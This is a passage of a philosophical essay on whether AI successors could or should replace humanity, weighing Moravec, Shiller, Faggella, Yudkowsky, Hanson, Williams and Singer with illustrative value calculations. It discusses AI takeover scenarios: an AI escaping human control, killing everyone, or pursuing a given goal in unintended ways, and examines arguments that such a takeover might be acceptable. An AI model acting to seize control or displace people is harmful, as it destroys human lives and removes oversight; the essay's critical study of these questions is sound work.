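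Finneron-Burns also concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue in machines, without humans, than for humans to go extinct. This doesn't follow from the definition alone. If "humanity" means only beings with human bodies, a world of happy uploaded minds is a world without humanity. But it still contains friendship, discovery and a great deal of happiness, which an empty world does not. Someone who thinks it no better than an empty world must argue that these things don't matter, or don't matter without us. Finneron-Burns recognises that people who insist on human bodies must explain why bodies matter, and she appeals to the kinship we feel with our own kind. That kinship may give us a reason to value human beings and so prefer a human future, but the reason would be just as strong or weak if we defined "humanity" more broadly.

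Ord says that if we give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the term "humanity" should include them. A moral agent can respond to moral reasons, which is different from having moral status. A baby has moral status before it can respond to moral reasons, and a machine might be able to follow moral arguments without having feelings or interests of its own. Ord might count such a machine as part of humanity, but Greaves and MacAskill would not. The choice between their definitions depends on whether we care more about a being's ability to act morally or its ability to have a good life.

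Mogensen accepts that the definition will depend on our ethical commitments. If we want to preserve humanity because it is an existing thing of value, as Cohen thought we should preserve a good painting, it is natural to count only successors whose minds and bodies are similar to ours. If we mainly want good values to guide the future, we may not care about this similarity. In both cases we choose the definition based on what we already value, so we can't use it to justify those values. Ruth and Clara could accept the same definition and still disagree about whether to fund the laboratory.

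Whether the lives of digital people matter depends on whether they have moral status, not on whether we call them human. This is true however many of them there could be. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates that a civilisation spread across the Milky Way could produce 10³⁶ lives if all its members were biological, and 10⁴⁵, a billion times as many, if digital life were possible.

The same is true of the AI that kills everyone. On the most widely accepted view, a person's death harms her to the extent that her life would have been better if she had not died then. A young woman who steps in front of a bus may lose fifty good years. But Mogensen notes that if the crash had only injured her, she might have died a few weeks later, so her death would seem to have deprived her of very little. To see what she lost, we apparently have to imagine that there was no crash. Similarly, to see what the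 world lost when the AI took over, we would have to compare the AI's future with the one people would have had if nobody had built it. We would need to know whether the AI was conscious, whether it was happy, and whether it made or understood anything worthwhile. Once we knew all that, and how much each of these things mattered, calling the AI human would not change the comparison.

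## Artificial intelligence as humanity's legacy

Clara would be content for intelligent and happy machines to replace us. She might think that if humanity were about to end anyway, it would be better to leave such machines behind than to leave nothing. Or she might think that people should let machines replace them even if humanity could go on.

AI successors could be a consolation if humanity is doomed without being a good reason to replace it. Suppose that an empty world has a value of 0, a world of AI successors 60, and a continuing human world 100. If humanity is doomed, leaving successors gains 60. If it isn't, replacing it with them loses 40. Successors are a consolation as long as their world is better than an empty one, but replacement is justified only if their world is better than the human one by enough to make up for whatever people lost in the change.

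### A consolation if humanity were ending

In *Human Extinction and AI* (2024), Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose AI as insurance against the complete loss of humanity's legacy. They argue that if runaway climate change or an uncontrollable pandemic were going to kill everyone, AI systems could succeed us and preserve some of what was valuable about human life. *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on their article, explains that they regard human extinction as a tragedy and don't present replacement as an ideal.

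The commentary objects that the money might be better spent on preventing extinction, but concedes that ignoring the worst case would be irresponsible when nobody can be sure of avoiding it. The better use depends on the numbers. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10%, and a fund can either reduce it to 9% or give successors a 50% chance of being ready in time. On the values above, prevention gains 1% of 100, or 1. The successors would be needed and ready in 5% of cases, so preparing them gains 5% of 60, or 3. These figures are invented, but they show that someone who would never choose replacement might still pay for a fallback, provided that the successors would be worth 60.

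Creating successors as insurance against human extinction might not work if AI caused the extinction. A superintelligent system that had escaped human control could stop the successors from getting started, perhaps to use their computers for its own purposes. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that this would depend on whether a network of successors was ready and able to resist. According to the commentary, anyone who could build such a network would have solved the problem of making AI safe, and the network could presumably protect humans as well. People would therefore either be unable to build the network or not need successors to replace them, so the proposal makes more sense when the threat is a plague.

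Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the superintelligence that ended humanity might be a tolerable successor. According to the commentary, this is unlikely. In the usual scenario, people build a powerful system as a tool, and it pursues the goal they gave it in a way they never intended. For example, a system built to cure cancer might give everyone the disease to find a cure sooner. People would design such a system to be effective, without trying to give it moral status or a life worth living, so there is little reason to expect it to have either. This is a good reason not to count on a tolerable successor, but it doesn't rule one out. Nobody designed human beings to have moral status either, and if consciousness tends to come with intelligence, a tool could become conscious by accident.

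Lavazza and Vilaça also seem to allow that successors without any conscious experience could be psychologically continuous with us. According to the commentary, this is coherent, because an unconscious system could perhaps have states that play the same roles as our beliefs, desires and memories, and so be linked to us in the way that Parfit's continuity requires. If knowledge, achievement and friendship are good for someone even when they feel nothing, we might survive human extinction as such systems and continue to benefit. But the commentary suggests that few people would accept extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even if they became brilliant pianists or finished a novel that nobody would ever consciously read. If so, few should take much comfort in unconscious successors, who resemble the unfeeling descendants in the earlier test of bare persistence.

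The commentary concludes that the proposal would be far more attractive if the successors were conscious. It also distinguishes "malignant" extinction, in which people die, from "benign" extinction, in which the species ends because its members have become something else. The successors would then be the original people, so the consolation would not be only that others benefit. But this requires copying or transforming those people, and a new machine that inherited our better qualities would not save anyone's life.

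### Machines as children

Many successionists, who think it would be good or at least acceptable for AI to replace humanity, want successors even if humanity isn't in danger. The most familiar argument for this is based on the idea that machines are our children, which Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, popularized in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that genes defined our remote ancestors almost completely, while people now also depend on a growing body of culture stored in brains, libraries and computers. He expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, this culture could pass from one generation of machines to the next without human beings. He also thought that biological inheritance serves us badly, since our genes usually survive in our relatives but much of what we worked hard to learn dies with us.

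In a 1995 *Wired* interview excerpted by Elon University, Moravec said that robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults before them. He added that robots were much more likely than biological children to resurrect us.

Comparing artificial intelligence to humanity's children is partly right. Parents know that they will die and that their children will think differently from them, and they usually aren't horrified. But when children outlive their parents, humanity continues, so the comparison is reassuring about extinction only if machines are already enough like children. Calling them "progeny" won't persuade anyone who doubts that they are. The comparison also gives no reason for machines to be our *only* children, since a couple who adopt a daughter don't normally see this as a reason to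 have no grandchildren by their son.

Moravec's own forecast allows for both. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he predicted that robots would surpass humans in mind and body in about fifty years, and that taxes on robot companies would then support "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race". Human voters would keep control on Earth and build obedience to a large body of law into the companies' software. Anyone who wanted to become much more than human would have to give up their legal rights and leave the planet.

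Moravec expected that, beyond Earth, the transformed humans and the companies that had lost their human customers would redesign themselves as they wished. He called them "Exes". Each would keep a rarely altered "constitution" of general principles, which would serve as both its DNA and its moral code. He thought many Exes would remain decent, because beings who live very long and remember everyone they have dealt with benefit greatly from a reputation for honesty. But he also predicted that an entity that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, and that humans who waited too long to transform themselves might routinely be eaten too.

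On this account, decency lasts because it is useful to those who practice it. That may be enough to preserve honest trading, but it isn't obvious that love or music would help planet-sized beings compete, and Moravec expected the constitutions themselves to evolve by Darwinian selection. Successors that kept only the useful parts of what they inherited might not carry on what we cared about, so we can't judge how good their future would be from their descent alone.

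### Better lives in place of human ones

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues for replacement directly from how good the successors' lives would be. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way we wish, including the capacity to feel joy and fall in love.
2. It will be fairly easy to leave out human defects such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and ageing.
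3. We should make later generations much better off when this costs us relatively little, even if different individuals will exist as a result.
4. The same land, energy and materials would support better lives if we gave them to artificial beings than if we gave them to humans.
5. Therefore, once we can create such beings, we should bring about our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

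Shiller does not want anyone to kill themselves or be forced to accept the change. Humanity could end by having artificial children instead of biological ones, or by making each generation much smaller than the last. The last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial children for company. Shiller leaves open how strong the reason for replacing humanity is. People may have a right to have human children, and might do nothing wrong by exercising it, but he thinks replacement would be the "good and decent thing".

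To defend the third premise, Shiller starts from a weaker one that most people accept, that it would be wrong to enrich ourselves slightly by causing severe global warming. This would be wrong even though the people who suffered from it would owe their existence to our choice, since different policies lead different people to meet and have children. Shiller thinks that if we must not make the future much worse for our own small benefit, we should also make a small sacrifice to make it much better. The distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them may not apply here, because if our choice determines who will exist, there may be no particular person whom we make worse off. He therefore thinks the rule must be against choosing lower wellbeing over higher.

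This is a serious argument, and it does not depend on the claim that more happy beings always make the world better. Someone could be neutral about creating happy people but still think that, if we do create someone, we should choose those who will have better lives. But Shiller's premise includes a condition about how much we would lose, and people disagree about what counts as a loss. The loss might be small if the end of humanity would deprive us only of children who resemble us, but if humanity has final value, we would lose that too.

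One of the three objections Shiller answers is that struggle and imperfection make life meaningful. He agrees that lives may need obstacles, but argues that it would be a remarkable coincidence if human beings already had exactly the right amount of misery, and that we could give artificial beings whatever flaws were good for them. Another objection is that we could improve human beings instead. He thinks it would be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that weren't designed for repair, and that humans would still need a lot of food and space. This answer may underestimate how hard it is to start from scratch, since he assumes in his second premise that we will be able to choose our creations' characters.

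The remaining objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as pandas and whales do. Shiller replies that artificial beings could be more varied than we are. He also says that if preserving a species is valuable, a token number of humans in small communities would probably be enough.

This concession answers one form of Frick's argument rather well, since Frick wants humanity to last but does not think each generation must be large. Yet if the small communities survive, humanity does not go extinct. Suppose the Earth could support either 1 billion humans with a wellbeing of 8 each or 10 billion artificial beings with a wellbeing of 12 each. Giving all the resources to the artificial beings would produce a total wellbeing of 120 billion. Setting aside a thousandth of the resources for a million humans would reduce that total by 112 million, less than a tenth of one per cent. Even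 a very modest value for humanity's existence would justify this loss. Shiller's argument might then support a large artificial population, but it would no longer support the fifth step.

He invites sceptics to reject one of his assumptions, and says it is hard to see what about us could be irreplaceable except our naturalness, which he thinks is an arbitrary thing to prize. Cohen's defence of existing valuable things suggests another possible answer. The museum in Cohen's example can keep its old painting without claiming that it has a quality no new painting could have. Similarly, someone can grant that artificial beings could have all our good qualities, and to a greater degree, without agreeing that we should give up humanity for them.

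### Worthy successors and an impartial view

Daniel Faggella holds that the goal of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself". He has promoted the idea at gatherings for people who work on AI. About 100 guests attended one in a San Francisco mansion, according to a *Wired* report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Faggella has also interviewed Hanson about what kinds of posthuman intelligence should steer the future.

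It is hard to object to a successor that we would gladly prefer, because the definition already includes our preference. The difficulty is saying what would make that preference a good one. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a September 2025 symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences where Faggella offered an answer. He suggested that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared humanity to a torch carrying this flame, which AI might carry much further, producing kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine.

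If he is right about consciousness, we have a reason to want AI to carry the flame, at least if AI can be conscious. But people can light a second torch without putting out the first. Each person's life also matters to the person living it, so human beings are more than carriers of something precious that might do as well elsewhere. The torch image makes it easy to forget that discarding the old torch would mean people dying or losing their hopes of grandchildren.

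A researcher at a major AI company told a reporter that it would be all right if humans did not survive, since AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. This would be a modest legacy, because a machine might perfectly record every love letter ever written without loving anyone.

Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, and says that successionism is not a fringe view. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. In an interview that Qureshi presents, the journalist Jasmine Sun describes meeting someone who thought superintelligent AI deserved a future more than human "monkeys" did, but she doesn't think the belief is common in AI laboratories. Faggella says the big laboratories avoid discussing humanity's end because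 their incentives don't permit it, according to Futurism, which cites *Wired*.

A utilitarian can argue for AI successors by comparing AI with an asteroid. An asteroid that killed everyone could end civilisation on Earth and the enormous number of good lives that might have followed. An AI that killed everyone might build its own civilisation. If its members lived as well as our descendants would have, the world would lose the people now alive, but not the trillions of later lives. So people who want to delay AI to prevent extinction can't simply appeal to the value of the whole future, as they could with the asteroid. They also have to consider people alive today who would die of diseases that faster progress might have cured.

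The size of the difference depends on what the AI civilisation would be worth. If the human future is worth 100 and the AI's future is worth *v*, reducing the chance of an AI takeover by one percentage point gains:

*(100 − v) / 100*

| Value of the AI's future (*v*) | Gain from one percentage point less risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 0 |
| 150 | −0.5 |

The figures exclude the harm to people living at the time, which could be reason enough for caution. Apart from that harm, someone who is certain that the AI's future would be as good as ours would see no gain in preventing the takeover, however many lives are at stake.

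Few people should be certain of this. If *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 100, its average is 50, and preventing a takeover keeps half its value. If *v* is equally likely to be 0 or 200, its average is 100, and the gain disappears. Ignorance doesn't make the average exactly 100, even if, as a defender of the argument might say, we know too little to favour either assumption and anyone who assumes the AI's future would be worse is biased towards humans. Ignorance also gives us a reason to wait, since people who postpone a takeover can still allow one later if they learn that the AI would live well, but can't undo one they have allowed. The strength of that reason depends on how much would be lost by waiting and whether anyone would use the time to find out how the AI would live.

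The argument also does not show that AI should replace humanity. It removes one reason to resist a takeover, but gives no reason to favor one unless *v* is greater than 100.

### Consciousness, distinct individuals and worthwhile pursuits

To estimate *v*, we need to know what the successors would be like. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander describes two extremes. In the optimistic one, robots and cyborgs spread through the galaxy, remember us fondly, quarrel about politics and make art, though we couldn't understand it. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine with the goal of making paperclips kills everyone and turns the galaxy, including all records of human history, into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between and suggests several conditions that would make him more willing to accept it.

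The first is consciousness. Alexander thinks its disappearance from the universe would be a loss, perhaps a total one. If we are lucky, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have it. But it may be that only a few kinds of information processing produce it. In humans it seems closely connected with brain waves, and he points out that existing AI systems have nothing like them.

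Researchers have not settled whether any existing AI system is conscious. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues propose deriving indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and checking which indicators a system has. Global workspace theory, for example, links consciousness to a limited store of information that many specialised processes can use at once, and researchers can look for such a store in a computer program. But the theories disagree, and some imply that no program of the usual kind could be conscious, so the results can only make it more or less likely that a system is conscious.

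A chatbot's remarks about its own feelings are poor evidence that it has any, because it has learned from the writing of people who do. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tried a more direct test in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the internal pattern that represents a particular concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best model detected and named the concept about a fifth of the time. It seems to have some unreliable access to its own internal states, but so does a thermostat with a fault light, in a sense, and Lindsey did not claim to have found consciousness. Recommending on present evidence that AI replace humanity would mean risking almost everything on a guess that AI can feel.

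Alexander's second condition is that there should be distinct individuals. Companies already run millions of copies of the same model, but he thinks that many copies working together might be more like a hive mind than a nation. This condition is less basic than consciousness, because a single vast mind might be very happy. But that mind could not have friends or learn from someone who disagreed with it, and love between people is a large part of what makes human lives go well. Whether individuals are distinct also affects how many lives there are. If a million copies had exactly the same experience at the same moment, we might wonder whether that was a million good lives or one life stored a million times.

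The third concerns art, science, philosophy and curiosity. Physics is useful for almost any goal, so a machine built to make paperclips would study it. It would have no use for music, which Alexander thinks may be a by-product of how the human brain happens to work, or for art that people make partly to impress one another. Intense training for a single goal could remove such pursuits, so successors might know far more than we do without enjoying any of that knowledge.

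Some people hope to avoid the question by merging with AI, so that the successors would be us. Alexander doubts that this will happen by default. Surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but holding a sword has always been more useful. A chip that added numbers for us would be little better than a calculator, and a real merger would mean rewiring the brain so thoroughly that it might no longer be ours. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, a grandmaster and a chess program together could beat the program alone, but Alexander notes that the human now adds nothing. If other kinds of work follow the same pattern, merged beings would soon be worse at them than AI alone, and competition wouldn't favour merging. People might still want to merge for reasons unrelated to competition.

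Even if successors met every condition, Alexander would accept them most readily if they did not replace us by force. He thinks AI he could accept won't appear by default, and that making it would take much the same work as making AI that people could trust to decide humanity's fate. If so, someone who wants a worthy successor has nearly as much reason as anyone else to develop AI slowly.

### How much of our values a successor must keep

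Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued against trusting intelligent successors to find worthwhile pursuits of their own. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, he claimed that any future "not shaped by a goal system with detailed reliable inheritance" from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. He would welcome a future of strange beings with pleasures we could not share, but he thinks we would get such beings by passing on our values rather than by leaving our successors to form their own.

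He gives three examples of minds that have inherited almost everything:

- A mind that lacks boredom finds the best possible experience and repeats it until the end of time.
- A mind that wants feelings without what they are about enjoys the sensation of making discoveries and helping friends, but never makes a discovery or has a friend.
- A mind that puts no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy.

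The claim that one omission can make a future worthless depends on how the values of different things combine. Suppose that ten things matter, that each scores between 0 and 1, and that nine score 1 while the tenth scores 0. If the value of a future is the average of the scores, it is 0.9, so losing one thing lowers the value by a tenth. If we multiply the scores instead, the value is 0. Multiplying also makes small losses serious, since ten scores of 0.9 have an average of 0.9 but a product of about 0.35.

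Conscious experience does seem indispensable, because it is hard to see what value other goods would have if nobody felt anything. The claim that boredom is indispensable too is less convincing. A mind that repeated one wonderful hour forever would miss a great deal, but a hedonist would see nothing wrong with that, and even someone who found it dull might prefer it to an empty universe. Yudkowsky's argument requires only a few things to be indispensable, and he admits he doesn't know whether a mind could make discoveries without being conscious. His examples make it plausible that a successor could be very intelligent and still not worth having, but they don't show that every small departure from human values would make a successor worthless.

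Yudkowsky also has to explain why a successor would not come to care about such things by itself. He thinks boredom feels like a universal value only because evolution gave it to us, and that most possible minds would explore as much as was useful and then repeat the best option they had found. A mind needs a standard of improvement to move from human values towards something better rather than at random, and as far as he knows, the only copy of our standard is in our brains. He therefore judges the successors' future by human values, though he need not claim that these are the best from some outside point of view. Anyone who recommends successors must also judge their future by some standard.

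Hanson's *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) responds to a newer version of the argument, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As Hanson summarises it, the book argues that we can't tell from how a mind was trained what it will want in new circumstances, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sex with contraception. The book also argues that because happy or valuable states of mind are rare among the possibilities, AI systems probably won't have them, and will kill us to get whatever they do want.

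Hanson objects that the same reasoning applies to human descendants. Selection and culture will change them too, so they would also end up joyless and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people he has talked to reply that AI would change faster, or that human desires are less pliable. He doubts that calendar time matters, as opposed to how much happens to the beings concerned, and he thinks culture makes humans very pliable. He also thinks that happiness is probably common among minds, that a mind's training is some guide to what it will want, and that people might go on influencing AI long after they build it.

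His objection works well against anyone who thinks that humanity's values are safe as long as humans are in charge. The Aztecs and the Victorians were human, and both would disapprove of our values. But most cultural change leaves many basic human capacities intact. A baby from ancient Egypt would probably grow up normally in modern Cairo, and would get bored, feel pain, make friends and laugh without anyone having to arrange it. Human descendants will inherit these capacities as long as their brains stay much the same, whereas an AI would have to get them from its design or training. So human descendants and AI differ greatly in this respect over the next few centuries, but the difference will shrink over millions of years, or if people redesign their own genes.

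If Hanson is right about the distant future, we should be less confident about human descendants, but that doesn't make AI successors any better. Someone who thought both futures would eventually be worth 20 would have little reason to prefer either, and less reason to sacrifice much for humanity's survival.

We may also be able to predict more than Yudkowsky thinks. Falk Lieder, commenting on a copy of Hanson's post, argues that a taste for ice cream was foreseeable, because an animal that evolved to detect sugar with limited precision will respond to anything sweet enough. Another commenter, Erich Grunewald, replies that nobody could have foreseen poetry, chess or monasticism in this way. A third quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AI with dogs. Breeders selected for gentle dogs and got them, and AI companies are likewise selecting for friendliness. This is a reason for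 optimism about AI that people still control, but a successor that had taken over would be more like the dogs Boudry calls feral, which choose their own mates.

### Which reasons for survival an AI successor would satisfy

Even if the successors are conscious individuals with worthwhile pursuits, whether they could take humanity's place depends on why we wanted humanity to survive. The table applies this question to five such reasons.

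| Reason for humanity's survival | Would an AI successor satisfy it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Future people would have good lives | Yes, if the successors are conscious and live well | The argument counts good lives, and the beings who live them don't have to be human. |
| Humanity has final value | Mostly no | A successor could share the capacities that make humanity valuable, but it would not be the existing thing that we have reason to keep. |
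| The living depend on there being people after them | For some people and some activities | A successor could read our books or continue our research, but it could not be the human grandchild that someone hopes for. |
| Humanity has unfinished projects | Yes for science, if the successor can understand and care about it | A theory of all physical forces would complete the project whoever found it, though a project meant to help human beings would lose its point. |
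| The world should contain moral agents | Yes, if the successor can respond to moral reasons | This reason calls for beings capable of responsibility, whatever they are made of. |

The third row depends on facts about people's attachments. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that robots and other artificial beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by giving us what he calls a collective afterlife, in which human-like lives go on after we die. His proposal could help someone in Scheffler's infertile world. A historian who despaired because nobody would read her work might recover if conscious machines would read it with interest. Scheffler's cancer researcher would not, since there would soon be no patients for her treatment. Even the historian would recover her confidence only if she accepted the machines as her readers, which she might refuse to do.

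On the question of final value, the distinction that matters most is between taking comfort in successors if humanity is lost and choosing to replace humanity with them. If fire has already destroyed a cathedral, its parishioners may be comforted by a new one that uses the old plans and some of the rescued glass. They would be much less happy if the architect proposed demolishing the old cathedral to build the new one. Similarly, if humanity were doomed, successors who shared our capacity for language, music and moral reasoning could comfort us. Frick and Cohen could both accept this without wanting anyone to bring humanity to an end.

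A successor could satisfy one reason for valuing survival but not another. A machine that followed moral arguments perfectly but felt nothing might satisfy Jonas, who wanted responsibility to remain possible, but it would add no good lives to the world. A population of blissful machines that couldn't tell right from wrong would add good lives without satisfying Jonas. It is unclear whether an unconscious machine that completed physics would satisfy Knutzen, since it might not understand or care about what it had found.

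Only the first reason could easily favour replacing humans over keeping both humans and machines. Machines can take over part of the work of physics without humans dying out, and the presence of humans does not reduce the number of moral agents in a world with moral machines. But if humans and machines compete for the same energy and land, every human life might take the place of several better ones. Someone who only wants to maximise wellbeing would then have a reason to reduce the number of humans to zero. In the earlier example with a million humans, however, removing them all would increase wellbeing by less than a tenth of one per cent, so even a slight doubt about the machines' consciousness would be enough for that person to keep a few million people alive.

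## Whether people may prefer a human future

Suppose we knew that the machines would be conscious, happy, wise, and at least as good as we are by every impartial standard. Someone could still want humans to continue. Google co-founder Larry Page and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, quarrelled over whether that preference is a prejudice.

*The control key* (2023), an extract from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk published in TIME, describes an argument between Musk and Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Musk said that without safeguards, AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would just be the next stage of evolution. Musk answered that human consciousness was a precious flicker of light in the universe. Page thought this sentimental, asked why consciousness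 in a machine would not be just as valuable, and called Musk a "specist", someone biased in favour of his own species.

Page's question is a good reply to what Musk had said, because if consciousness is what makes us precious, conscious machines are precious too. But Musk answered the accusation differently. Astral Codex Ten quotes him as saying that he was pro-human and liked humanity. In that answer, he doesn't claim that humans have anything machines lack.

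Accounts of the quarrel differ on when it happened and what Page said. Some reports date it to 2015 and Isaacson dates it to 2013, according to IBTimes UK's *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist' Who Prefers Humans*. In 2026, Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, he said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Page takes a milder position in Isaacson's account, defending machines on the condition that they are conscious. Musk also told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist, so he had some reason to make the quarrel sound stark.

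### The charge of speciesism

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and Peter Singer made it famous in his book *Animal Liberation* (1975). Both were writing about animals. Singer argued that equal pains matter equally, whatever species the sufferer belongs to. We can extend the charge to AI successors as follows:

1. A being's species, or the material of its body, is morally irrelevant in itself.
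2. Someone who prefers a human future to an equally good AI future favours their own species for its own sake.
3. Favouring one's own race for its own sake is racism, which is unjustified.
4. Favouring one's own species for its own sake is unjustified for the same reason.
5. Therefore, the preference for a human future is unjustified.

Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* describes Page as objecting to treating life forms as inferior "just because they [are] silicon-based rather than carbon-based". But people can prefer something without thinking the alternative inferior, as when a man would rather have dinner with his sister than with a stranger.

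The fourth step doesn't distinguish between two kinds of favouritism: mistreating conscious machines and not wanting to create them. If conscious machines existed and could suffer, a person who ignored their pain because they were machines would be making the same mistake as a racist. The charge is much weaker against a person who would rather nobody built such machines, because machines that don't exist have no pain to ignore.

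This reply doesn't fully rebut the comparison, because some racists also care about who will exist. A man might be sad that, after three centuries of happy marriages between people of every colour, nobody will have skin as pale as his. He wouldn't stop any of the marriages, but his preference still seems ugly. A Cherokee woman who hopes that there will still be Cherokee people in three centuries seems quite different. She probably cares about a language, a history and a way of life, whereas people can't share in or carry on pale skin in that way.

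The preference for a human future could resemble either of these. Vox reports that Faggella told the New York symposium on worthy successors that people could tie their moral aspirations forever to "23 chromosomes". Someone who cared only about chromosomes would be like the man. But most people who want humans to continue probably care about childhood, families, jokes and growing old together, and are more like the Cherokee woman. If AI successors could share enough of that life, these people might find that they care less about the species than they thought.

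### Williams and the human prejudice

The best-known defence of favouring humans is Bernard Williams's essay "The Human Prejudice", published in 2006 after his death. Williams argues that we care about humans from our own point of view, which is the only one we have. He denies that this requires believing humans are important to the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view from which we could be important or unimportant. Vox's article similarly says that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us".

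Williams also thinks the comparison with racism fails. Racists seldom say that we should treat a man better just because he is white. They usually add false claims about intelligence or character. But when someone says that we should rescue a person because she is a human being, most people accept that as reason enough.

Williams then imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They know our history well, and conclude that things will never go better in this part of the universe until they remove us. If impartial standards were all that mattered and the aliens were right, we should help them. Williams thinks that when someone proposes helping them, the only question left to ask is "Which side are you on?"

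Singer replies to Williams that people ask this question in wars and in ethnic and religious conflicts, to imply that anyone who doubts their own side is a traitor. White Americans who supported civil rights heard it from their neighbours. If loyalty to our own side is enough to answer the charge of speciesism, it seems to answer the charge of racism too.

Williams could say that loyalty to one's race depends on false beliefs, while people can stay loyal to humanity after learning the truth about animals and machines. But people can also be loyal to their country without false beliefs, and that loyalty doesn't entitle them to treat foreigners however they like. The same limit applies to the idea that humans are valuable to us, since conscious machines would presumably be valuable to themselves. If we and they needed the same land, neither side could settle the dispute by saying that it mattered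 to itself. Singer's reply is therefore right about what loyalty can justify doing to others. It is less convincing against someone who only hopes that humans will continue, because people commonly have such hopes for their families and countries without wronging anyone.

Some successionists respond to people's loyalty to humanity with predictions about its future. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, accepts that people naturally favour their family, their nation and then "team human". According to Truthdig, he replies that no team is sure to win forever, and that humans are badly adapted to living on other planets. Richard Sutton, a leading machine learning researcher, says that succession to AI is inevitable and that we should not resist it. But football supporters have no reason to change sides just because their team will probably lose. Even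 if succession is inevitable, people may have good reason to delay it, just as they go to the doctor although they will die one day.

### Attachment to our own kind

Some opponents of successionism prefer their own kind without claiming that humans are better, just as they prefer their relatives to strangers with similar qualities. They admit that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required a biological body. But they would not sterilise or kill their relatives to make room for cleverer, kinder and happier people, and they see no more reason to do this to their species. They would still be glad to leave a good successor behind if humanity were doomed anyway.

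This is a partial reason of the kind that Handfield thinks is strongest, and evolution probably explains much of it. But inborn preferences aren't always good. Many people also have an inborn urge to hurt their rivals, and they rightly resist it. A defender can reply that this urge conflicts with other things people value, while fondness for humans need not. Whether it does depends on what it leads people to do. They would give up a great deal of joy if they filled every habitable planet with humans to leave no room for happy machines, but very little if they kept one planet among thousands.

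People can also become attached to beings unlike themselves. Adoptive parents love children who share none of their recent ancestors, and someone who met an artificial child might come to love it as much as a grandchild, and might then no longer prefer a human future. But the chance that people would come to love their successors does not oblige them to agree to those successors now, just as a woman is not obliged to marry a man she might grow to love.

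These opponents usually accept gradual change. Apes slowly evolved into us, and hardly anyone thinks this was a tragedy for the apes. In a contrasting thought experiment, chimpanzees breed llamas for meat, and over time the llamas become highly intelligent and morally good. The llamas then painlessly sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. Most people would find this more disturbing than the evolution of apes into humans, even if the llamas' civilisation were as good as ours.

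The most obvious difference is that the llamas sterilised the chimpanzees, presumably without their consent. To see whether anything else matters, we can suppose that the chimpanzees understood the choice and all freely decided to raise young llamas instead of their own young. Nobody has forced anything on them, but their line still ends, whereas the apes in the other story have descendants. Someone attached to her own kind can reasonably care about this difference, but an impartial observer who thought the two civilisations equally good would have much less reason to care.

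Opponents of successionism sometimes add that each generation must endorse the next. Human evolution doesn't meet this condition, because no early ape considered whether its descendants should become human, and natural selection worked partly through the early deaths of less well-adapted individuals. We are glad of the result, but other successors would also be glad of the changes that produced them. The condition is more useful as advice about changes people can now choose, such as editing their children's genes, because parents can think about one step and refuse the next.

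This kind of attachment doesn't always require bodies or slow change. Suppose someone copied a whole family into a computer, where the copies and their descendants lived and evolved at enormous speed. If these lives were as real as ours, some of the same opponents would accept the descendants coming out to repopulate the world. But they would insist that the computer simulate every generation fully, since a person values her children for themselves and not only for the grandchildren they might produce.

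### Loyalty to the people now alive

The family comparison also supports a rival loyalty. People love particular relatives, so perhaps they owe loyalty to the particular humans now alive rather than to *Homo sapiens* and its possible descendants. Some people sympathetic to AI have argued this way, saying that advanced AI could speed up medical research and save old people who would otherwise die. Delaying AI to protect the species might therefore sacrifice existing people for the sake of people who may never exist.

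About 60 million people die each year, so if AI could prevent every death, delaying it by ten years would lose about 600 million lives. An AI that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion. The delay would therefore save more existing people than it lost if it cut the chance of such a disaster by more than 7.5 percentage points (600 million divided by 8 billion). If AI could prevent only half the deaths, a cut of more than 3.75 points would be enough. Someone who cared only about people alive today could favour either speed or delay, depending on how dangerous they thought AI was and how much safer a delay would make it.

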